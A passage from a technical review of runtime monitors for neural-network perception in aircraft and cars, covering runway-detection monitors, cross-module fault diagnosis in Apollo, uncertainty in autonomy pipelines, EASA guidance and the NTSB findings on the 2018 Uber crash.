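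This approach monitors the network's input but bases its threshold on the behaviour of the whole system, as the detector by Gupta and colleagues does. Unlike that detector, it uses a map and rules that engineers can inspect, but they have to think of each fault beforehand. A map made with black squares gives little information about a cracked lens or water droplets, and He and colleagues demonstrated the approach without reporting how often it misses hazards or raises false alarms.

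He and Schumann later added a second network, which performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt. When dirt appears in a region that is dangerous for the first network, the monitor switches to the second. This lets the aircraft keep taxiing where a single-network design would have to stop. To prevent chattering, an example rule in the 2023 version of their work allows a switch only if the second network has been inactive for 20 seconds and the image has been poor for 10 seconds.

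He and Schumann argue that the monitor provides assurance for the second network even though nobody has verified the network itself. That assurance is limited by the quality of the simulated map it is based on, and under F3269 an unverified network cannot serve as the recovery function. Their design therefore includes a conventional, verified fallback for cases in which neither network meets the requirements.

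## Runway detection: three monitors in series around one network

A landing system that navigates by camera must first find the runway in the image. A neural network draws a rectangle around the runway, and other software then calculates the aircraft's position from where the runway appears. Dario and colleagues put three monitors around one such network, each with a different observation point, and scored them all on the same images. This makes them easier to compare directly than the monitors built around TaxiNet, where each team used its own simulation and measure of success. However, the comparison covers only single images and no simulated landings.

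The network is a small version of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector. The team trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways.

### The three monitors and their order

The **ODD monitor** checks whether the aircraft is where the system is specified to work. The specification requires clear daylight, no fog or rain, and a single, fully visible runway with distinctive markings. The aircraft must also be inside a landing cone, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out, on a descent path of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees and no more than 4 degrees to either side. The specification also limits roll, pitch and yaw. The monitor compares the aircraft's position and attitude with these limits. In flight, GPS and inertial sensors could supply both measurements. Engineers could easily verify such a rule, but it covers only the cone because the data set contains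 no weather information.

The **OOD monitor** is the simple check on an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and edges. The team set its limits by fitting a curve to each property's values in the training images and marking off the extremes, such as the outermost 1 per cent.

The **model-scope monitor** looks for signs that the network has made an error. For each rectangle the network draws, the last layer before the output produces a short list of numbers. The team collected the lists for correct detections in the training images and grouped similar ones. The smallest and largest values of each number in a group define a box, and the monitor rejects any new detection whose list falls outside every box. Suppose each list had two numbers, and in one group the first ran from 2 to 5 and the second from −1 to 1. A detection with the values 3 and 4 would fall outside that group's box because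 4 is greater than 1.

The idea of dropping the incorrect detections comes from Guérin and colleagues, who found that a network's errors on its own training data tend to be outliers that stretch the boxes. Dropping them raised the share of errors that a box monitor caught from 75 to 77 per cent on average, with almost no loss of precision.

The ODD and OOD monitors come before the network because they can run without it, and the model-scope monitor comes after it because it reads values that the network computes. The ODD check goes first because Dario and colleagues treat the training distribution as part of the ODD. This order saves computing time and determines which monitor is recorded as rejecting an image when two would have rejected it, but it doesn't affect which images the system rejects, since one alarm is enough.

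### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Dario and colleagues use three measures, each a share of all n test images:

- Safety gain = (wrong outputs that the monitor rejects) / n
- Residual hazard = (wrong outputs that the monitor accepts) / n
- Availability cost = (correct outputs that the monitor rejects) / n

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate. An output is wrong if the network misses the runway or draws a rectangle that doesn't match it. Two rectangles match if the area they share is at least 70 per cent of the total area they cover, which is stricter than the more common threshold of 50 per cent. A rectangle of the right size therefore counts as an error if it is shifted sideways by 18 per cent of its width.

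The measures come from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, who defined them more generally. Let S be the total safety score that a system collects after a given input, and M the total score for progress on its mission. Then, averaged over all inputs:

- Safety gain = S with the monitor − S without it
- Residual hazard = S with a perfect network − S with the monitor
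- Availability cost = M without the monitor − M with it

The general version covers what happens after the alarm, which can greatly change the result. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that has to brake for a pedestrian stepping out between parked cars, and ran the scene 53 times with different image faults. Their monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or if detections jumped between frames. It looked good when scored image by image, with an availability cost of only 6.5 per cent. But when they scored what happened to the car, the monitor had prevented half of the accidents and lost 80 per cent of the driving time. The simulated car never moved again after an alarm, so one early false alarm could keep it stopped for most of a run. The 80 per cent figure is harsh because a real car could set off again, but the per-image score does not show the problem at all.

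They also tested a monitor that checks possible emergency landing sites for a drone. It removed about 80 per cent of the hazard when they scored each site separately, but only about a third when they scored the site the drone finally chose. Rejecting a good site can leave only worse ones. Rejecting an image during an aircraft's final approach isn't automatically safe either, because the aircraft can't simply stop.

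### Results on ordinary images

The network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the test images. Together, the three monitors caught the errors on 9.7 per cent of the images and missed those on 10.5 per cent. They also rejected correct outputs on 31.1 per cent of the images, or 39 per cent of all correct outputs. Dario and colleagues consider this availability too low for a safety-critical system.

The last two columns of this table follow from the published figures:

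| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors caught per correct output lost | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2% | 0 | – | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 0.29 | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 0.27 | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 0.61 | 18.1% |
| ODD + OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 0.27 | 19.5% |
| ODD + model scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 0.36 | 17.6% |
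| OOD + model scope | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 0.35 | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 0.31 | 17.7% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would catch about 0.25 errors for each correct output it rejected, because the network makes 20.2 errors for every 79.8 correct outputs. The ODD and OOD monitors did only slightly better. The ODD monitor rejected about 450 images, and the network was wrong on about 102 of them, compared with about 92 in a random selection of the same size, a difference that could be due to chance. The model-scope monitor rejected about 235 images and caught 88 errors, where a random selection would have caught 47.

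A designer who already has some monitoring will care more about what each monitor adds to the other two. Added last, the model-scope monitor catches 2.3 points of errors and rejects 3.6 points of correct outputs, or 0.64 errors caught per correct output lost. The ratio is 0.24 for the ODD monitor and 0.21 for the OOD monitor. The images that the ODD and model-scope monitors accept also contain 0.21 errors for every correct output, so on this test set, adding the OOD monitor did no better than discarding some of those images at random.

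The error rate on accepted images matters most if the system responds to a rejection by taking another image. All three monitors together lower it only from 20.2 to 17.7 per cent. Residual hazard falls by half mainly because the system uses far fewer of the network's outputs.

Dario and colleagues report that the gain from combining the monitors nearly equals the sum of their separate gains, and take this as a sign that the monitors complement each other. The separate gains add up to 12.7 points, but the combined gain is 9.7, about a quarter less. If the monitors caught errors independently, the combined gain would be about 10.2 points. Three monitors that rejected images at random would also overlap this little, so the small overlap is weak evidence that each one detects its own kind of error.

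The figures make the two input-side monitors look somewhat worse than they should. About a fifth of the test images lie outside the landing cone, and availability cost counts every correct output there as a loss, even though the system isn't supposed to operate there. On a normal approach, the ODD monitor would seldom raise an alarm. The OOD monitor's limits should exclude only a few per cent of the training images, yet it rejected 19 per cent of the test images. The 22 training runways were probably too few to represent ordinary runways, and a more varied training set might lower the monitor's availability cost considerably.

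Another problem with the 20.2 per cent error rate is that it seems to include many empty outputs, which are easy to catch. Every test image contains exactly one runway. The network found 78.1 per cent of the runways, so it missed about 480, but 86.9 per cent of the rectangles it drew were correct, so it drew only about 260 wrong ones. It must therefore have drawn nothing on at least 220 images, a tenth of the set. (This is a rough estimate, because missing 21.9 per cent of the runways doesn't quite fit an error rate of 20.2 per cent.) Inside the ODD a runway is always in view, so an empty output is always wrong, and a one-line check would catch it without rejecting any correct outputs. That check might catch about as many errors as the three monitors did together. An empty output is also probably less dangerous than a rectangle in the wrong place, since the software that calculates the position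 can detect that the rectangle is missing.

### Corrupted images

The case for the OOD monitor comes from a second experiment. Dario and colleagues damaged the test images with brightening, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. The recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not react. These are four of the fifteen results, again as shares of all images:

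| Damage | Network wrong | OOD monitor: errors caught / correct outputs rejected | Model-scope monitor: errors caught / correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy noise | 81.6% | 81.6% / 18.4% | 4.7% / 8.5% |
| Light noise | 31.9% | 31.9% / 67.9% | 3.9% / 11.4% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 19.9% / 58.7% | 5.7% / 8.6% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% / 13.4% | 6.2% / 10.8% |

Under heavy noise, the OOD monitor caught every error, while the model-scope monitor caught about 6 per cent. The OOD monitor did so by rejecting every image, as it did in five of the fifteen conditions. This was the right response under heavy noise, because the network was wrong four times out of five. But the OOD monitor also rejected nearly every image under light noise, even though the network was still right on 68 per cent of the images.

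The model-scope monitor did worse than chance under heavy noise. The network was wrong on only about 36 per cent of the images the monitor rejected, compared with 82 per cent of all images. Dario and colleagues explain that the monitor depends on the network's own processing, so whatever disturbs the network also disturbs the monitor. Empty outputs may also contribute, because the monitor checks the numbers behind each rectangle and may have nothing to check if the network draws no rectangle.

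The monitors' roles can overlap in fog. The specification excludes fog, but the ODD monitor has no weather data, so the OOD monitor ends up enforcing that part of the ODD. The 58.7 per cent loss of availability in medium fog is therefore partly an artefact of the scoring, because the system shouldn't be landing in fog anyway. Frosted blur is more worrying because at medium strength it nearly doubled the network's error rate but apparently changed the four measured properties very little. The two monitors together caught only 11.2 percentage points of the 38.6 per cent error rate.

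The best observation point therefore depends on what goes wrong. Errors on ordinary images are best detected inside the network, while camera noise or overexposure is best detected in the image before the network processes it. Detecting that an aircraft is outside its approved approach path requires a monitor that reads its position. A designer can't choose between these monitors based only on how often each problem occurs, because a rare camera fault can spoil every image of an approach, so taking another image doesn't help, whereas an isolated error on a good image may be gone in the next one.

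### Should a monitor look for unfamiliar inputs or for errors?

Researchers disagree about whether detecting unfamiliar inputs is a reasonable stand-in for detecting errors. Guérin and colleagues argue that the two are different targets and that monitors should be judged only on how well they detect errors. One reason is their finding that even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some errors. Another is that nobody can say exactly where "unfamiliar" begins. If someone gradually brightens an image, there is no obvious point at which it leaves the training distribution, and only the training images themselves are certain to be inside it. Whether the network's output is correct is much clearer, and developers can check this for any labelled test image.

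The choice of target also changes which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors in 54 test settings and got different rankings for the two targets. A box monitor was clearly the most cautious when the target was errors, but not when it was unfamiliar images. A developer could easily pick the wrong monitor by relying on scores for unfamiliar images. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitor thresholds, also targets errors for similar reasons, and points out that even the training data usually contain images that the network gets wrong.

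The main argument on the other side comes from safety assurance. Hodge and colleagues stress that a safety case, the documented argument that a system is acceptably safe, holds only under the conditions it was written for. If an image lies outside those conditions, the developer has no evidence that the network will be right, even if it happens to be. On this view, rejecting a correct output on such an image loses nothing the developer was entitled to rely on. This argument is persuasive for an image outside the ODD, but much weaker for an ordinary runway image that merely has more edges than the 22 in the training set.

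Separating the choice of monitor from the way it is scored resolves much of the disagreement. The noise results show that a monitor for unfamiliar inputs can be excellent at detecting errors caused by some faults, but it can also be nearly useless on ordinary images, which a test on unfamiliar images alone would not have revealed. Ferreira and colleagues recommend scoring monitors by the errors they catch, using test data that include every threat identified in the safety analysis. Guérin and colleagues also want test sets to include unfamiliar images, and note that studies of error detection rarely do this.

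### What EASA asks of monitoring

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, asks for both kinds of monitoring. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. According to its objectives, a developer should design the system to:

- monitor that its inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution
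- monitor that its outputs stay within the specified performance limits
- indicate how confident it is in each output, and monitor that this confidence stays at the specified level

The developer should also make sure that the results of this monitoring are recorded.

The first objective covers both the ODD and the OOD monitor. The second is difficult to meet directly, because the correct output isn't known in flight. The model-scope monitor comes closest to meeting the third, though it only accepts or rejects an output and gives no level of confidence. None of these objectives sets a number for how many errors a monitor must catch or how many correct outputs it may reject. As the first objective is worded, a developer could meet it with a monitor that detects errors no better than chance.

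EASA describes Issue 02 as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance, and its rulemaking is still under way. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. According to the terms of reference, that work is based on Issue 02. In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 for comment, which extends to more autonomous systems and further techniques such as reinforcement learning. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask applicants how they will detect degraded performance, drifting data and unexpected behaviour once a system is in service, but it leaves the choice of method to the applicant.

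## Driving software with several learned modules: checks between modules

Driving software usually contains several learned modules that pass data to one another. In Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, one network lists the obstacles in camera images, another lists those in lidar data, and a radar supplies a third list. A fusion module merges the three lists. Other modules estimate the car's own position, predict where each obstacle will go, plan a path and steer. Designers can put monitors around each network, as with the runway detector, but they can also compare the modules' outputs.

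Errors can shrink or grow as they pass from one module to the next. If the camera network misses a pedestrian whom the radar detects, the fusion module can keep the pedestrian on the merged list, which stops the error there. But suppose a detector places a parked car correctly in one image and half a metre too far forward in the next, a tenth of a second later. A module that calculates speed from those two positions would get 5 metres per second, and a prediction for three seconds ahead would be about 15 metres off. Averaging over many images largely prevents this, so a detection error that is serious in one system can be harmless in another.

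An error in localisation, the estimate of the car's own position and heading, shifts every obstacle's position on the map. If the heading is wrong by one degree, an obstacle 60 metres ahead moves about a metre sideways, perhaps into the wrong lane. Comparing the camera's obstacles with the lidar's would not reveal this, because the error shifts both by the same amount.

### The diagnostic graph

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) presents a way to combine many such comparisons. It separates fault detection (deciding whether anything is wrong) from fault identification (working out what is wrong).

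Their method starts from a diagram with the modules and their outputs as nodes. Each node has a list of ways it can fail. The camera network may receive an image unlike its training data, for example, and its list of obstacles may omit an obstacle, put one in the wrong place or give one the wrong class. Consistency tests then link the nodes. One test counts the obstacles on the lidar and camera lists, within the area that both sensors cover, and fails if the numbers differ. A failed test shows that at least one of the lists is wrong, but not which. Further links record what the designers already know, such as that a module is faulty whenever its output is. (Strictly, the nodes of the finished "diagnostic graph" are the individual failures, and each test connects to all the failures it could reveal, which may be one, two or more.)

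The tests need only the modules' outputs, so they work for both learned and conventional modules. A monitor around a single network can also be added to the graph as a test linked to only one failure.

### Locating a fault among three modules

Suppose a camera, a lidar and a radar module each produce a list of obstacles, and three tests each compare a different pair of lists. A test passes if both lists are right and fails if exactly one is wrong. If both are wrong, the test can pass or fail, because two wrong lists may happen to match.

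| Faulty modules | Camera–lidar | Camera–radar | Lidar–radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | pass | pass | pass |
| Camera | fail | fail | pass |
| Lidar | fail | pass | fail |
| Radar | pass | fail | fail |
| Camera and lidar, same error | pass | fail | fail |
| Camera and lidar, different errors | fail | fail | fail |
| All three, same error | pass | pass | pass |

If at most one module is faulty, each fault produces a distinct pattern of test results that identifies the faulty module. With two faults, the pattern no longer reliably does so. Suppose the camera and lidar networks both miss a deer because neither had deer in its training data, while the radar detects it. The test results are the same as when the radar alone reports an obstacle that isn't there, so a majority vote would identify the radar, the only correct module, as faulty.

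Probabilities help identify which modules are wrong only if they account for shared causes. Suppose each module is wrong in 1 image in 1,000. If the errors are independent, a radar fault is about a thousand times as likely as the camera and lidar both being wrong. But if deer appear in 1 image in 500 and the camera and lidar networks always miss them, both being wrong is twice as likely as a radar fault.

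The general condition for locating faults comes from research on computers with many processors that test one another, which began in the 1960s. Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, adapted it to perception. A system is t-diagnosable if the test results always identify every faulty module, provided that no more than t modules are faulty. A system of n modules has this property if and only if:

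- n ≥ 2t + 1
- at least t other modules test each module
- for every whole number p from 0 to t − 1, any group of n − 2t + p modules tests more than p modules outside the group

The first condition requires the faulty modules to be a minority, so three modules allow one fault and five allow two. Each module also needs enough others testing it. In one of the paper's examples, five processors form a ring, each tests only the next, and a faulty processor may return any result. Each processor is tested by only one other, so the system can locate one fault but not two.

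The third condition excludes systems that split into separate groups. For example, six modules could form two groups of three, with each module testing the other two in its group. This meets the first two conditions for t = 2, but two matching faults in the same group still outvote that group's one correct module, so the two groups need tests between them.

### Results on Apollo

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone tried their method on Apollo's obstacle detection in a driving simulator. They built ten difficult scenes, including a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck, an overturned truck and two turkeys on the road, and varied the time of day and the weather. Eighteen tests compared the outputs of the camera, lidar, radar and fusion modules in pairs, checking separately for missing, misplaced and misclassified obstacles. The tests ran every 0.3 seconds and produced 1,650 sets of results,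 165 of which were used for the final evaluation.

They compared three kinds of method for identifying the faults:

- The deterministic method finds the smallest set of faults that could explain the failed tests.
- The probabilistic method learns from labelled examples how often each test misses a fault or fails without one, then searches for the most probable set of faults.
- The learned methods are graph neural networks, trained to predict the faults directly from the pattern of test results.

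They also included two simple rules. One marks both outputs as faulty whenever a test fails. The other marks only the less reliable one, using a fixed ranking with radar first, then fusion, lidar and camera.

| Method | Accuracy on outputs | Accuracy on modules |
|---|---|---|
| Mark both | 89.1% | 72.1% |
| Mark the less reliable | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| Deterministic | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| Probabilistic | 96.7% | 83.0% |
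| Best learned method | 96.5% | 82.0% |

These accuracies overstate how well the monitors detect faults, because most outputs had none. The 165 sets of results contain 1,980 yes-or-no labels for the outputs, and the published figures imply that only 146 were faults. A monitor that never reported a fault would have been 92.6 per cent accurate. The probabilistic method found 98 of the 146 faults, missing about a third, and reported 17 that did not exist, which is still a useful result.

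The fixed ranking was best at identifying the faulty module, although it needs no training. It may suit these scenes particularly well, and it would fail badly if the radar were the faulty sensor.

The more elaborate methods were also no better at detecting whether any output was faulty. All five methods in the table were right 88 or 89 per cent of the time. Antonante and colleagues conclude that a simple rule is enough for detection. If the car's only response is to brake, the designer can skip the inference and brake whenever a test fails, provided the false-alarm rate is acceptable. The probabilistic method took less than a millisecond, so computing time is not a reason to avoid it.

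If the tests behave as in the three-module example, Apollo's graph is always enough to identify up to three active failures. But a faulty output also makes its module count as faulty, so faults in two modules amount to at least four failures. The theoretical guarantee therefore covers only one faulty module. The deterministic method in the experiment used a weaker assumption, that a test may pass whatever is wrong, which gives no guarantee. It ignores passed tests, which probably explains part of its lower accuracy.

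Another scene, in which a deer crosses the road, shows the value of these checks and their main weakness. The radar detected the deer and the camera network did not, so the test between them failed 7.19 seconds before the collision. At 8.43 metres per second, the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. Then the deer moved out of the radar's field of view and into the lidar's. The lidar network missed it too, so the camera and lidar lists matched, every test passed and the alarm stopped. A car that had braked and then resumed its speed at that point would again have been heading for the deer. The alarm returned once the radar could detect the deer again.

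The researchers repeated the scene ten times in different light and weather, with no false alarms and an average warning time of 7.54 seconds. Ten runs of one scene are weak evidence about false alarms on ordinary roads, and the researchers did not connect the alarm to the brakes. They suggest that the test could store earlier detections of the deer, since an obstacle that leaves a sensor's field of view has probably not vanished. This would help in the repeated scene, but not with an animal that the radar never detected.

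### Do better uncertainty estimates improve the whole pipeline?

Modules can also pass on a measure of how uncertain they are. In *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of improving this measure on the whole system's safety depends heavily on the modules that use it.

One of the two systems warns pilots about vehicles on the runway before landing. A network detects possible vehicles in images from a Boeing aircraft and gives each detection a confidence score. A tracker then combines the detections over time and estimates the probability that each vehicle exists. The scores are well calibrated if, for example, detections with a score of 0.8 are right 80 per cent of the time.

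The researchers compared three trackers that use the scores. The "naive" tracker takes each score at face value. The "regression" and "histogram" trackers use the average and spread of recent scores and interpret them using earlier data. Poor calibration sharply increased the naive tracker's errors but affected the other two much less.

This matters when a designer sets a requirement for the detector. If l is the calibration error and the system may produce a bad result with probability at most α, the requirement is

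Σ P(bad result | l) × P(l) < α

where the sum runs over all levels of calibration error. Suppose a tracker gives bad results on 10 per cent of well-calibrated tracks and 60 per cent of badly calibrated ones, and the limit is 20 per cent overall. Then fewer than a fifth of the tracks may be badly calibrated. If a better tracker lowers the 60 per cent to 30, up to half of them may be. Improving the tracker can therefore be an alternative to improving the detector's scores.

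A comparison with a fourth tracker, which does not use the scores, is less encouraging. The last column shows the share of tested brightness changes for which the miss rate stayed within a chosen limit.

| Tracker | Missed vehicles | False tracks | Brightness changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores scores | 21.7% | 4.8% | 93% |
| Naive | 28.6% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Regression | 22.7% | 7.5% | 77% |
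| Histogram | 20.4% | 7.9% | 82% |

The histogram tracker missed slightly fewer vehicles than the tracker without scores, but it produced many more false tracks and tolerated fewer changes in brightness. When the detector misses a vehicle entirely, even a better tracker has no score to use.

The other system is a driving pipeline, which Deglurkar and colleagues ran on 12,452 recorded situations from Boston and Singapore. A network predicts the path of the nearest road user, a planner chooses the car's path and a controller refines it. One planner responds to uncertainty by keeping the car farther from the road user, and another by keeping it in the centre of its lane. The researchers first set the uncertainty value by hand to values from 0 to 1 and left the prediction unchanged. Higher values generally made the first planner safer, whether the prediction was good or bad. A predictor that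 always reported maximum uncertainty would therefore do well on safety, even though its reports would carry no information.

They then used two real measures of the predictor's uncertainty, the spread around the most likely manoeuvre and the spread between alternative manoeuvres. In the table, lower is better, and zero is the result of a planner that knows the road user's true future path. The safety cost measures lost distance to other road users, apparently in centimetres. The driving cost also includes progress, lane position and control effort.

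| Planner | Uncertainty measure | Safety cost | Driving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores uncertainty | – | 0.46 | 1.44 |
| Keeps away | Around likeliest manoeuvre | 0.38 | −0.76 |
| Keeps away | Between manoeuvres | −2.63 | 2.90 |
| Keeps to lane | Around likeliest manoeuvre | 7.77 | −0.49 |
| Keeps to lane | Between manoeuvres | 8.28 | −0.19 |

Only one combination beat the ordinary planner on both safety and overall driving, and its safety gain was tiny. Switching to the other measure made the same planner safer but worse at driving overall. Lane keeping, often the default safe behaviour, brought the car closer to other road users.

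So a designer cannot choose an uncertainty measure, or an alarm threshold for it, by testing one module alone. But the researchers didn't measure how much a system gains from better calibration, because they never compared results before and after recalibrating a module. They also analysed single decisions, without the feedback through which a car can correct or worsen an earlier error.

### Does an unusual input matter if the decision is still safe?

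Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue more broadly, in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, that a robot's monitors should judge unusual inputs by their effect on the robot's decisions. Their example is a delivery drone whose camera network fails to detect objects unlike those in its training data. Missing a distant bird of an unfamiliar breed is unlikely to cause a collision, but missing a nearby tree may well cause one. Both inputs are unfamiliar, so a monitor for unfamiliar images could raise the same alarm for each.

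Whether errors cause a crash also depends on how long they last. A drone can tolerate an isolated miss that would be fatal if it lasted for two seconds. A network trained only on daytime images may fail repeatedly at night, and Sinha and colleagues ask how many consecutive misses it takes to cause a crash. Their position paper reports no experiments, but the taxiing results are consistent with this view, since the aircraft sometimes recovered from large network errors and left the runway after small ones.

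The argument is convincing for deciding when to brake or land. It is harder to apply to an object the network has missed, because the monitor can't distinguish a distant bird from a nearby tree unless something else has detected the object. Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend using other sensors, which again means comparing modules.

The argument is also incomplete because a fault with no immediate effect can remove the protection against a later one. Suppose the camera and radar each miss 1 per cent of pedestrians, independently, and the fusion module keeps every pedestrian that either detects. The system then misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000. If mud covers the camera, the system misses 1 in 100. The car will usually behave normally, so a monitor that checks only the car's decisions may not react until the radar also misses a pedestrian. A check that compares the camera's detections with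 the radar's would fail for almost every pedestrian.

Antonante and colleagues give other reasons to locate faults. Different faults require different responses, developers need to know which module to improve, and regulators may need to trace the cause of an accident. Knowing which module is faulty also permits a milder fallback. If the camera has failed, for example, the car might continue slowly on lidar and radar. If the monitor reports only that something is wrong, the car needs a fallback that uses none of the suspect modules.

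Sinha and colleagues note that saving data only after an incident isn't enough, because the whole system should fail extremely rarely even when its learned parts often make mistakes. A team that didn't also record harmless errors would have very little data for retraining.

A system can meet both aims by treating them separately. Whether an alarm stops the car should depend on the fault's likely consequences. If a fault has no immediate consequences, the system can record it in a maintenance log, or lower the car's permitted speed if the fault removes a backup. Designers can then tolerate many more false reports in the log than if each one stopped the car.

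### Components from other companies

Many manufacturers buy learned components and have no access to their training data or internal values. This rules out the guards on neuron values and the box monitors described earlier. The simple check on brightness and edges also has nothing to compare new images with, because the buyer doesn't know which images the supplier used. A buyer can still compare the component's outputs with those of other modules. Apollo's radar, for example, delivers finished detections from its own built-in software, and the tests between modules treat them like any other list of detections.

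Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, tried another approach: predicting whether the whole system is about to break a safety limit. They also lacked access to Boeing's TaxiNet, so they used TinyTaxiNet, a smaller open-source network, for one of their two tests. The other test used a network that steers a simulated car.

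Their monitor is itself a neural network. It receives the component's recent outputs, the conditions of the run, such as weather or time of day, and the recent values of a safety metric. For a limit of 5 metres from the centreline, the metric is

y = |distance from the centreline| − 5

so a value of zero or more is a violation. The monitor forecasts a range of values for each of the next three seconds, about the time a person needs to take over. A designer can base the alarm on the middle of the range or on a more cautious value near the top. If an aircraft is 3.8 metres from the line, y is −1.2. If the middle forecast for two seconds ahead is −0.4 but the cautious one is 0.1, only the cautious setting raises an alarm.

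The researchers trained four forecasting models on 1,996 taxiing runs and 175 short driving episodes. These are the results for the best model:

| Safety limit | Middle forecast: alarms correct / violations predicted | Cautious forecast: alarms correct / violations predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft within 5 metres of the centreline | 99.3% / 98.5% | 92.4% / nearly 100% |
| Aircraft heading within 5 degrees | 80.4% / 61.8% | 30.8% / 93.2% |
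| Car within 5 metres of the lane's centreline | 88.0% / 62.7% | 60.5% / 98.5% |

The aircraft's position results are impressive, but they probably overstate how well the monitor predicts violations. In many runs, the aircraft settled into following an imaginary line more than 5 metres from the real one. It is easy to predict that an aircraft already outside the limit will still be outside it a moment later, and the published figures don't separate these cases from new violations. Heading violations were much rarer and are a harder test. The cautious setting predicted most of them, but more than two-thirds of its alarms were false.

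The models also trained on the earlier parts of each run and were tested on the last part of the same run, so the monitor's results may not hold in a new place or in new weather. Forecasts for 12 seconds ahead were generally less accurate than those for three.

It is also unclear how much the monitor gains from the component's outputs. One of the four models, DeepAR, could not use them and relied on the conditions and past values of the metric. At the cautious setting, DeepAR also predicted nearly all the position violations, although only 71 per cent of its alarms were correct. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the outputs, but much of the warning may come from the aircraft's own movement.

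The best model took about 2 milliseconds per forecast on a data-centre graphics processor. Sharifi and colleagues compare this with control cycles of roughly 10 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, though a car's computer would be slower.

Measuring the safety metric is a bigger obstacle. The monitor needs the true distance from the centreline while the system is running. The simulators supplied this distance, and accurate GPS could provide it on a taxiway. But a car that gets its lane position only from the purchased camera network has no independent measurement to give the monitor.

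## The 2018 Uber test-car crash: factory emergency braking switched off

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car run by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. Volvo had equipped it with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but this system was off whenever Uber's software was driving.

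The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash for twenty months. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's data. Four layers could have prevented it or softened the impact: Uber's learned perception software, the emergency logic that acted on its results, Volvo's emergency braking system, and the human operator in the driver's seat.

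### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for Herzberg | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and moving along the next lane |
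| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; too late to steer around her; one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Delay ends; alert sounds; software plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | – | Operator turns the wheel |

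The car hit her at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The radar detected Herzberg in good time, when the car was still about 107 metres away, but Uber's software had trouble predicting where she would go. It labelled each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other", then predicted the object's path from its label and earlier positions. It generally expected vehicles and bicycles to travel along their lane, and it treated "other" objects as stationary.

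Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. Someone who has moved a metre and a half sideways in the last second will probably do the same in the next, but the software could not predict this without those positions.

Keeping the earlier positions might not have been enough to predict Herzberg's path. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the software had a short history of her positions and still predicted that she would move along the next lane. It also did not predict by default that pedestrians would cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed, but only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one.

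The NTSB found that the software reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so a monitor that only checked whether the equipment was working would have raised no alarm. A check between perception and path prediction could have flagged an object whose label kept changing. But labels may also change often for harmless objects. The investigation gives no figures for this, so it is unclear how many false alarms such a check would raise.

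### A delay to prevent false alarms

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed (the "jerk" limit). It then held back braking for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. The software did not alert her when the delay began. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres.

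If the hazard was still there after the delay, the software braked hard only when it could avoid the collision within both limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even if braking hard would have reduced the force of the impact.

Under these rules, the car could brake hard only if the danger eased during the one-second wait, for example because the person moved. An emergency already required more braking than the limits allowed, and waiting normally increased the braking needed. If the person stayed in the way, the car would only sound the alert and slow gently.

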